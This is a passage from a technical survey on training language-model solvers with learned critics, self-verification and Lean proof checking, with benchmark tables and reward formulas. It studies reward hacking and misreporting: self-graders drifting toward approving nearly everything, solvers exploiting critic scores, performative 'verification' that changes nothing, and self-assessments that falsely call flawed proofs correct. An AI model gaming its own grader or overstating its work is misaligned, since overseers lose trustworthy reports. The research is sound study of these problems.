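The critic must not see the complete rollout it is judging. Manvi and colleagues derive the same condition as above, that the extra information must be independent of the solver's next choice. When they gave a critic the complete rollout and its reward, it repeated the reward at every token. Its training loss fell to zero, but every advantage would also have been zero.

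They then used the predictions to train the solver with PPO on 1,024 rollouts. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
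| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 |

With λ = 0, the ordinary critic's errors removed most of the benefit of training, as the bias formula would suggest, while the in-context critic gave by far the best results. These gains are much larger than GenAC's, though they come from a smaller solver and a very short training run. The critic had also learned from a large collection of earlier rollouts, but fine-tuning the solver on successful solutions from that collection raised its AIME accuracy only to 13.0 percent, so access to the data does not explain the result by itself.

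Manvi and colleagues attribute the weaker results at λ = 0.99 to greater reliance on the final outcome. Their formula doesn't support this for long solutions. For a token 1,000 tokens before the end, the outcome has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A more plausible explanation is that λ = 0.99 spreads the credit for a jump in value over roughly the 100 tokens before it.

The best setting is λ = 0, where the baseline argument offers no protection because the solver learns entirely from the critic's predictions. The experiment could not show whether a solver would exploit those predictions, because Manvi and colleagues kept the critic fixed and computed its values once. The solver therefore never produced new solutions that the critic could misjudge.

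## Models trained to check and correct their own steps

Most of the critics described so far are separate from the solver. In self-verification, one model writes a solution and also judges it. That judgment can play three roles in training:

- It can be an extra task. The model earns a reward for grading its solution correctly, on top of any reward for solving the problem.
- It can be a source of reward for the solution. The model's verdict then raises or lowers the score of what it has just written.
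- It can be a way to repair errors. The model finds a mistake and replaces it, and training uses the corrected work.

The solution to the coat problem gives £76 instead of the correct £57. If grading is an extra training task, the model earns a reward for judging that answer incorrect. If the model's verdict is used as a reward, the same judgment lowers the solution's score. If the model is trained to correct its mistakes, it recalculates the second discount from £90 and continues the solution.

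The systems in this section use self-verification as an extra task or to correct their own steps. When grading is an extra task, a known answer determines the reward, so the model gains nothing by approving bad work. A model whose own verdict is the reward can gain by approving its mistakes. *Stepwise Think-Critique* uses the model's verdicts as rewards for single steps, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a network that both writes and grades can drift into approving nearly everything.

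### S2R: attempts followed by checks

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, trained models to alternate between solving and checking. A response has the form

$$s_1, v_1, s_2, v_2, \ldots, s_k, v_k$$

where each s is a complete attempt and each v is a written check that ends in a verdict. After "incorrect" the model tries again, and after "correct" it stops. The checks serve to repair errors, and in one version of the training they also earn rewards of their own. The paper calls that version "process-level", but it scores whole attempts and whole checks, not steps within a solution.

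A "problem-solving" check solves the problem again and compares the answers. A "confirmative" check tests the answer without re-solving the problem. For the coat problem, it could work backwards from the £76 in change. Three coats would then cost £224, or £74.67 each, and undoing the two discounts would give an original price of £110.62 instead of £120. Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on MATH500.

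| Model | Kind of check | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers rejected | All checks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | problem-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% | 80.1% |
| | confirmative | 77.3% | 78.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | problem-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| | confirmative | 76.2% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | problem-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
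| | confirmative | 82.8% | 68.0% | 61.6% |

Problem-solving checks are right more often overall but lean towards approval, probably because the earlier solution influences them. Ma and colleagues therefore used confirmative checks. The last column shows that confirmative checks are less accurate overall than on either right or wrong first answers, so they must do much worse on later attempts.

A less accurate check can still produce better final answers. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, independently of earlier ones, and that the model keeps trying until a check accepts. If checks accept a share a_r of right answers and a share a_w of wrong ones, the final answer is right with probability

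$$\frac{p \, a_r}{p \, a_r + (1 - p) \, a_w},$$

which is higher than p whenever a_r is higher than a_w. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for step-by-step reasoning: checking helps if its error rates stay within certain bounds, and this does not require a strong checker. With p = 0.8 and the rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, confirmative checks give a final accuracy of 91.2 percent and problem-solving checks 89.4 percent, although confirmative checks make more mistakes. Real gains will be smaller, because a model that has failed a problem once is more likely to fail it again.

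Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 to 5,000 sequences of attempts and checks. The model itself generated the failed attempts, and GPT-4 wrote the checks. Sequences for harder problems contain more failed attempts, up to four attempts in total. The model learns to imitate the checks and the final correct attempt, but not the failed ones.

Reinforcement learning then takes one of two forms. The outcome-level version gives the whole response +1 if the last attempt is right and −1 otherwise. The process-level version scores each attempt and each check separately, giving +1 if its answer or verdict is right and −1 otherwise. The rewards for a response that corrects itself once are as follows.

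| Part of the response | Outcome-level reward | Process-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt (wrong) | +1 | −1 |
| Check that rejects it | +1 | +1 |
| Second attempt (right) | +1 | +1 |
| Check that accepts it | +1 | +1 |

Outcome-level training therefore reinforces the failed attempt along with the correction. Process-level training avoids this. Unlike *DeepSeekMath*, it also doesn't add later rewards to earlier ones. Its baseline is the average reward of actions with the same history. For example, it compares a second attempt made after correctly rejecting the first with other attempts in that position.

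The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | Outcome-level RL | Process-level RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 81.6 percent on MATH500, the gain that Ma and colleagues emphasise. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 84.4 percent with outcome-level rewards and 83.4 percent with process-level rewards. Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview gave 80.2 percent, so most of the initial gain did not depend on S2R's format. Reinforcement learning improved every model, but the main comparison includes no matched run without the checks, so the source of that improvement is unclear.

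The averages don't support the paper's suggestion that outcome-level rewards suit stronger models, which benefit from freedom to explore, while process-level rewards may help weaker ones. The two types of reward differ by more than half a point only for Llama, one of the weaker models, which does better with outcome-level rewards.

### RISE: grading fresh solutions

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RISE, which uses self-verification only as an extra training task and gives one reward per answer. In each update, the model writes eight solutions per problem, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a solution without an answer in the required format −1. The program then inserts some of these solutions into a new prompt, which explains the scoring and asks the model for a critique and a score. The model earns 1 if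 its score matches the program's. PPO trains the model on both tasks together, with one checking prompt for every eight problems in the solving batch.

The answer checker supplies labels for grading without extra work, and the solutions always come from the current solver. Liu and colleagues compared RISE with the same training without the checking task, averaging results over five mathematics benchmarks.

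| Solver | Solving, without checking task | Solving, RISE | Checking, without checking task | Checking, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

The large rise in checking accuracy should be compared with the score of a grader that gives every solution the same verdict. A grader that approves every solution is right as often as the solver is. Without the checking task, the models did only 3 to 5 points better than such a grader, which suggests that they approved nearly everything. A grader that rejects every solution would do much better, because most of the answers are wrong. If all solutions give an answer in the required format, this grader would score about 76 percent on the smallest RISE model's solutions, slightly above RISE's 74.5 percent,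 and about 57 percent on the largest model's.

RISE taught the smallest model to do more than reject answers. That model solves 54.6 percent of the MATH500 problems, so giving every answer the same verdict would be right at most 55 percent of the time, and the model's grades were right 75.9 percent of the time. But on AIME 2024, its grades were right 85.0 percent of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right about 97 percent of the time.

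The gains in solving are much smaller, and most of the largest model's 1.2-point gain comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fresh solutions with a fixed set from an earlier run, solving accuracy stayed about the same, while checking accuracy fell sharply. Fresh solutions therefore matter for learning to check, but they do not explain the small improvement in solving.

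A separate pass for every check adds to the cost of training. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, had the model write its solution and verdict in one pass, which took 51 to 71 percent of the training time of existing methods. The whole output receives a single reward:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

This reward encourages some overconfidence. If an answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.40 for calling it correct and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35 for calling it incorrect. Calling an answer correct gives the higher average reward whenever its chance of being right is above one third.

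### Does learning to check improve solving?

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by removing the reward for solving. The model still wrote solutions, but it was rewarded only for judging whether their answers were right. As in RISE, checking was an extra task with one signal per answer. Chen and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions in each batch, much as StepWiser balanced its labels.

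After 1,000 updates, models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve. Chen and colleagues also combined the two tasks in three ways. The stage-wise schedule runs 400 checking updates, then 600 solving updates. The alternating schedule inserts a checking phase after every few solving updates. The mixed schedule trains on both tasks in every update. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

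| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Stage-wise | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating between the tasks was the best way to combine them at every model size, and it beat solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The stage-wise schedule helped the smaller models but not the largest one, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.1 to 12.5 percent.

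However, the baseline may be weak. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to solve reached 70.9 percent on MATH500, and the one trained only to check reached 74.7 percent. Liu and colleagues measured 73.8 percent for the same Qwen model without further training. The two papers used different prompts and sampling settings, but training only to solve may have lowered the model's accuracy, and training only to check may merely have lowered it less.

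The largest model trained only to check also used fewer tokens per problem, 1,152 compared with 4,458 for the one trained only to solve. Chen and colleagues attribute this to fewer pointless checks, which they call "fake verification". Training still takes a lot of compute, because the model must first write the solutions that it learns to judge.

The paper also argues that learning to solve does not improve checking in return, but its results support this only for the smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, practice at solving raised accuracy in judging another model's solutions by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from practice at checking.

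Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a model with 560 billion. During reinforcement learning, the developers start a checking phase when the model stops improving at solving problems or seems stuck in a local optimum. The model then judges its own complete attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. The developers tie this task's influence on training to the quality of the solutions, so that the model cannot gain from shortcuts.

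Meituan chose checking partly because it is easier than solving and usually earns higher rewards. Checking may also restore a training signal when every solution to a problem fails. GRPO then learns nothing from the solutions, but it can still learn from several critiques of one solution if they reach different verdicts. Meituan reports that the checking phase sped up convergence and improved the model's solutions. The report gives no measurements from a run without the phase and no formula for what triggers it, so this is evidence that a developer found the method worth using at scale, but not of how much it helps.

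### InT: replacing the first wrong step

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, use self-verification for repair and train the solver on one corrected step. They collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in every one of 64 or 128 attempts. Their method, intervention training, has five stages:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model reads its attempt beside a reference solution, judges each step and identifies the first wrong one.
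3. It writes a single step to replace that one.
4. The solver continues 32 times from the earlier steps and the replacement. Yang and colleagues keep the replacement only if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
5. They fine-tune the solver on the earlier steps and the replacement, then train it with GRPO on final answers.

In the coat problem, the model would keep steps 1 and 2 and replace step 3 with "The second discount is 10 percent of 90, or 9, so a coat costs 81." If the first error is at step t and s̃_t is its replacement, fine-tuning raises

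$$\log \pi(\tilde{s}_t \mid x, s_{1:t-1}) + \sum_{i<t} \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1}).$$

This shows the solver what to write in place of the error, which a negative step reward does not. The solver also can't exploit a critic's score, because the GRPO training that follows bases its reward only on the final answer.

To solve a hard problem, a model has to find an approach that works. If it is given a reference solution, it can instead compare that solution with its own attempt and look for where the attempt goes wrong. Yang and colleagues tested how much this helps on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times.

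| Starting point for the 32 continuations | Problems solved at least once | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same steps and the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| Replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |
| Replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model, with the reference | 101 | 2.87% |

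The paper reports a 22-fold improvement in the success rate over continuing from the error. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the reported success rate is inconsistent with the number of problems solved. Solving 29 of 334 problems at least once in 32 tries implies a success rate of at least 0.27 percent, not the reported 0.07 percent. The number of problems solved rose less than threefold.

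Most of the benefit depends on the reference solution. Without it, the model's replacements solved only seven more problems than starting over. Even with it, only 1,076 of about 4,000 hard problems yielded a usable correction. The method does not need a larger model to write the corrections, but Gemini supplied reference solutions for problems that lacked one. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer, but a replacement can still pass on a key idea from the reference. The filter in stage 4 cannot separate replacements that succeed for that reason from those that succeed because the original step was wrong.

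The fine-tuned model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. Leaving the steps before the error out of the training text reduced this to 162, probably because the solver then made different mistakes before it could use the correction. Adding the successful continuation to the training text reduced it to 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that imitating the continuation limits the solver's later exploration.

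The final comparison used four sets of competition problems. For AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
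| Imitating fully rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

InT outperforms GRPO alone by 3.0 points. The paper's average shows a lead of 5.5 points because it includes the reward on the training problems. GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of the nearly 14 points that the paper highlights as a gain on IMO-AnswerBench.

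Training the solver to imitate the reference solutions was harmful, although they contain more information than a single corrected step. Their style differs from the solver's, and learning to copy them made its output more random. A corrected step is usually shorter than 200 tokens, in a solution of about 7,000, so nearly all the text remains the solver's own. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also trains a model to repair individual steps. The model first learns to prefer good steps to bad ones, then to check and correct its own. The paper reports better results than earlier step-level methods.

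A model can also learn to give feedback without seeing the reference solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, the critic learns to reproduce the feedback that the same model writes when it can see the solution. In that system, using the reference to train the critic improved repeated revision more than first attempts. A control solver, trained to revise its work using its own untrained feedback and no reference at any stage, raised its first-attempt accuracy from 23.7 to 29.8 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for a solver given the trained critic's feedback. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 39.4 percent for the control and 43.3 percent with the trained critic.

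### Do written checks change answers?

Reasoning models often write "let me verify" without then changing their answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that more than 90 percent of the reflections that eight models wrote after reaching an answer kept that answer, and usually less than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. These figures alone don't show that the checks were ineffective, because if a model's first answers are right 90 percent of the time, a perfect checker will also confirm 90 percent of them.

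*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured the probability that a model assigned to its answer as it wrote. The study examined 314 solutions in which the model appeared to check its work after committing to an answer. The answer never changed, and its probability barely moved in 90.1 percent of the 1,704 steps involved. These checks appear to have served no real purpose, although the result does not cover checks that a model makes before it commits.

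RISE offers little evidence that training fixes this. Liu and colleagues searched the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions for words such as "verify" and "recheck" and found them in 6.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for a baseline trained without the checking task. Among solutions with such words, 33.2 percent of RISE's were right, against 26.7 percent of the baseline's. But nearly all of that difference comes from AMC 2023, where the percentages correspond to 10 right out of 26 solutions for RISE and 2 out of 23 for the baseline. Explicit checks are too rare to account for much of RISE's improvement in solving problems.

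Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, which each model then had to continue. The model trained to check reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while training to solve problems helped only marginally. Since a model had to overcome the inserted mistake to succeed, training to check evidently improved its ability to repair errors. However, mistakes inserted by another model may be easier to notice than a solver's own.

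*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* provides the strongest evidence that the text of a check matters. The researchers gave the solver perfectly accurate verdicts and varied only the accompanying text. A bare message that the solution appeared to be incorrect showed the solver when to try again but not what to fix. Adding the untrained model's written feedback raised final accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 percentage points, and feedback from the trained critic added another 3.2.

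## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs and checking the checker

Most of the systems described so far depend on a known final answer, either to reward the solver or to train the critic. This doesn't work well for proofs, because a solver can reach the right answer without proving it, and some tasks have no final answer to match. Suppose the task is to find the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x. A solver that tries x = 1/2, 1 and 2 gets 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and answers 2. An outcome reward gives full credit for this, even though the solver hasn't shown that no other x gives a smaller value. If the task is instead to prove that x + 1/x is never below 2 for positive x, there is no final answer to check.

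DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, built a system for such tasks, which Shao, Luo and colleagues described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). One critic lists the issues in a proof and scores it. A second critic, the meta-verifier, checks whether those issues are real. Training rewards the solver both for good proofs and for judging its own proofs accurately.

### Training the critic and the meta-verifier

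Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs, revising them over several rounds. Experts gave a sample of the proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. Consider this proof:

1. A square is never negative, so (x − 1)² ≥ 0.
2. Therefore x² + 1 ≥ 2x.
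3. Dividing by x gives x + 1/x ≥ 2.

Step 3 works because x is positive. Dividing by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The proof omits this justification, so a strict grader might give it 0.5.

The critic reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of the issues and ends with a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the critic first earned

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

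where R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if not. Like the filters for ThinkPRM and GenPRM, this reward ignores the critic's reasons, so a critic could give the proof above 0.5 because of an imaginary mistake in step 2 and still earn full marks.

To fix this, experts also graded the critic's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on those grades. Its score, R_meta, became a third factor in the critic's reward:

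$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

According to the meta-verifier's instructions, an analysis gets 0 if all the issues it lists are false and 0.5 if only some are. These are the rewards for a correctly formatted analysis of the proof above.

| Critic's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the omission, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the omission and invents an error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
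| Only invents an error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from an explicit rule that the meta-verifier must treat an analysis as reasonable if it reports no issues, even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore penalizes invented flaws, while only R_score can penalize missed ones.

With the new reward, the average quality score of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that assigned the quality scores also supplied the reward, so some of the rise may reflect its biases. The critic could also have raised its quality score by reporting fewer issues, but that would probably have made its proof scores less accurate.

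*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. They trained one critic with rewards for its verdict alone and another with rewards for both its verdict and its reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the second critic rejected 72.1 percent of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3 percent for the first, and accepted about as many of the valid ones. Their meta-verifier compares each of the critic's analyses with an expert's, so it can penalize missed errors as well as invented ones.

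### Rewarding the solver for admitting flaws

When Shao and colleagues asked a solver to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic could easily find flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the solver's reward. The solver writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z of that proof, ending with its own score s′. The critic gives the proof a score s, and the meta-verification score covers the solver's analysis:

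$$R = R_{\text{format}} \left( 0.76 \, s + 0.24 \, R_Z \right), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Suppose the solver wrote the proof above and the critic scores it 0.5. If the solver points out the omission and gives itself 0.5, it earns

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.24 \times 1 = 0.62.$$

If it finds no fault and gives itself 1, it earns

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.50.$$

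Admitting the flaw raises the reward by 0.12, and repairing it would raise the reward to 1. If a proof has a fatal flaw, the solver gets 0.24 for assessing it honestly and nothing for claiming it is perfect. Because the proof has the larger weight, a solver can't do well by writing bad proofs and describing them accurately.

The incentive to report a flaw is weaker when the solver is unsure the flaw is real. Let q be the probability that a suspected minor flaw is real, and assume the proof is otherwise perfect. If the solver reports the flaw, R_Z is 1 when the flaw is real and 0 when it is not, for an average of q. If the solver claims perfection, the average is 1 − q/2. Reporting the flaw therefore gives a higher average only if q is above two thirds. Without the meta-verification factor, the threshold would be one half. The critic's own reward has the same form, so it can also favor overlooking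 uncertain minor flaws.

The absolute difference in the formula also discourages intermediate scores. If a proof has a 60 percent chance of deserving 1 and a 40 percent chance of deserving 0, a self-score of 1 earns 0.6 on average before meta-verification, while 0.5 earns 0.5. With a squared difference, like the one in GenAC's reward, 0.5 would earn 0.75 and be the better choice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that when a model states its probability of being right, its average reward is highest at the true probability only if the reward uses a proper scoring rule, such as one based on the squared difference.

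### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the solver improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the critic needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by checking each proof many times:

1. The critic writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the meta-verifier makes m checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
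3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid issue, the label is 1. In all remaining cases, the proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

Running more analyses catches more real flaws but also raises more false alarms, as with the union rule for voting over critiques, and the meta-verifier has to filter those out. If every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the critic learns to accept proofs with that flaw.

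This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figures.

### Results in November 2025

The final model wrote, criticised and revised its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Experts graded the results.

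| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 |

The first two results were at gold-medal level. They show that a model can write and check difficult proofs in ordinary language, but not how much each part of the training contributed. Shao and colleagues don't report training a solver without meta-verification or without the reward for self-assessment, and the competition scores also depended on the extensive search.

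The method is also hard to repeat because, according to Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) in *QED-Nano*, it is expensive and needs human judgments at several stages. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then trained it with GRPO, using a language model to grade each proof from 0 to 7 with a problem-specific marking scheme. The trained model scored 40 percent on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57 percent when it could revise its work over up to 2 million tokens.

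### One score for the whole proof

DeepSeekMath-V2 does not use step rewards. Its critic may identify step 3 as the problem, but GRPO uses a single reward for the whole response, so steps 1 and 2 get the same advantage as step 3. QED-Nano's marking schemes award points for intermediate results, but the grader adds them up into one reward per proof.

The single number also combines the proof's score with the self-assessment's score. Suppose a group contains four proofs that all deserve 0.5, two with honest self-assessments and two with self-assessments that claim the proof is perfect. The rewards are 0.62, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.50, so the standard GRPO formula gives every token in the honest responses an advantage of +1 and every token in the others −1. Training therefore favours two of the four equally good proofs because of the self-assessments that follow them.

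A designer could instead attach a penalty to each issue, as CAPO does for wrong steps in calculations. In the example, step 3 would receive less reward than the two sound steps before it. If a long proof had one bad lemma, the solver could learn to change that part and keep the rest.

However, critics are better at judging whether a proof is valid than at explaining or locating its errors. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3 percent of invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1 percent with an analysis that adequately matched the expert's. So about a quarter of its correct rejections had inadequate reasons or error locations. In those cases, a low score for the whole proof would still be right, but a penalty on the step the critic named might punish a correct step.

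A flat penalty per issue would also treat a slip in notation like a circular argument. Kong and colleagues had experts annotate whole proofs instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error is often trivial and a later one fatal. Some flaws aren't in any written step, as when a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero. And solvers could avoid penalties by making fewer checkable claims, a kind of exploitation that a later section examines.

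### Proof checkers such as Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Persuasive wording has no effect on this check. In Lean, the division in step 3 requires a proof that x is positive, which the author or an automated tool must supply. But the author must first translate the theorem and its proof into Lean, while DeepSeekMath-V2's critic can read ordinary mathematical prose.

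Lean can also supply step rewards, so researchers can test such rewards without a fallible critic. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained 7-billion-parameter solvers to write Lean proofs, which consist of commands called tactics. Every tactic in a successful proof received a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error received −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones received −0.1. Kim and Yun subtracted the group's average success rate from each tactic's reward and added the result to the GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

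The table gives the percentage of problems that one solver proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet undergraduate ones.

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactics | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 |

Combining the rewards gave the best result on MiniF2F and made no difference on ProofNet. With tactic rewards alone, the solver stopped improving early. The gains may be small partly because the formula hardly distinguishes sound tactics from faulty ones. If half the proofs in a group succeed, a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.55 from this term and a faulty one −0.60. Also, Lean checks whether a tactic is valid, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun did not compare Lean with a written critic.

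People still have to confirm that a statement checked in Lean means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it. The post also examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

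Lean can certify work far beyond the competition problems of 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, citing four checks:

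- The formal statement was the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had reviewed it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several separately written proof checkers accepted the exported proof.

The first check was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib. For the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, Xena reports that a proposed formal statement needs more than 10,000 lines of new code, and someone has to check all of it before anyone can trust a proof.

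## What goes wrong when solver and critic learn together

Lean's rules stay the same however much the solver changes. A learned critic offers no such guarantee, and its verdicts can stop tracking quality during training in three ways:

- A frozen critic goes stale. The solver begins to write solutions unlike those the critic learned from, and the critic judges them less accurately.
- A critic collapses. It gives nearly the same verdict whatever it reads, as TANGO's critic did early in training.
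- The solver and critic settle on shared errors. The critic approves more and more of the solver's work while both get worse.

These can overlap. For example, a critic that approves everything has collapsed and also accepts every error the solver makes.

### One network that writes and grades

Suppose a single network with weights θ writes an answer y to problem x with probability π_θ(y | x), then gives it the grade R_θ(x, y). Its average reward is

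$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, R_\theta(x, y),$$

and the product rule splits the gradient into two terms:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[ R_\theta \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta \right]}_{g_1} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla R_\theta \right]}_{g_2}.$$

The first term makes answers with high grades more likely. The second raises the grades of answers the solver already writes, whether they are right or wrong. With a separate, fixed critic, the grades don't depend on θ, so the second term is zero.

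In this invented example, the reward is the share of answers that the network accepts.

| | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 80% | 30% | 0.55 |
| Better solver | 60% | 80% | 30% | 0.60 |
| More generous grader | 50% | 90% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Very generous grader | 50% | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |

A ten-point increase in generosity raises the reward twice as much as a ten-point increase in accuracy. In the last row, the reward is close to its maximum, but the solver is no better than at the start. The incentive to improve has also shrunk, since a right answer now earns an average of only 0.1 more than a wrong one, down from 0.5 at the start.

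GRPO treats each grade as a constant, which removes the second term. Sharing weights is still risky because an update along g₁ also changes the grader. A small update of size η changes the average grade of the current answers by about η g₁ · g₂. This product is positive when the changes that favour well-graded answers also make the grader more generous, so grades can rise even if the answers don't improve.

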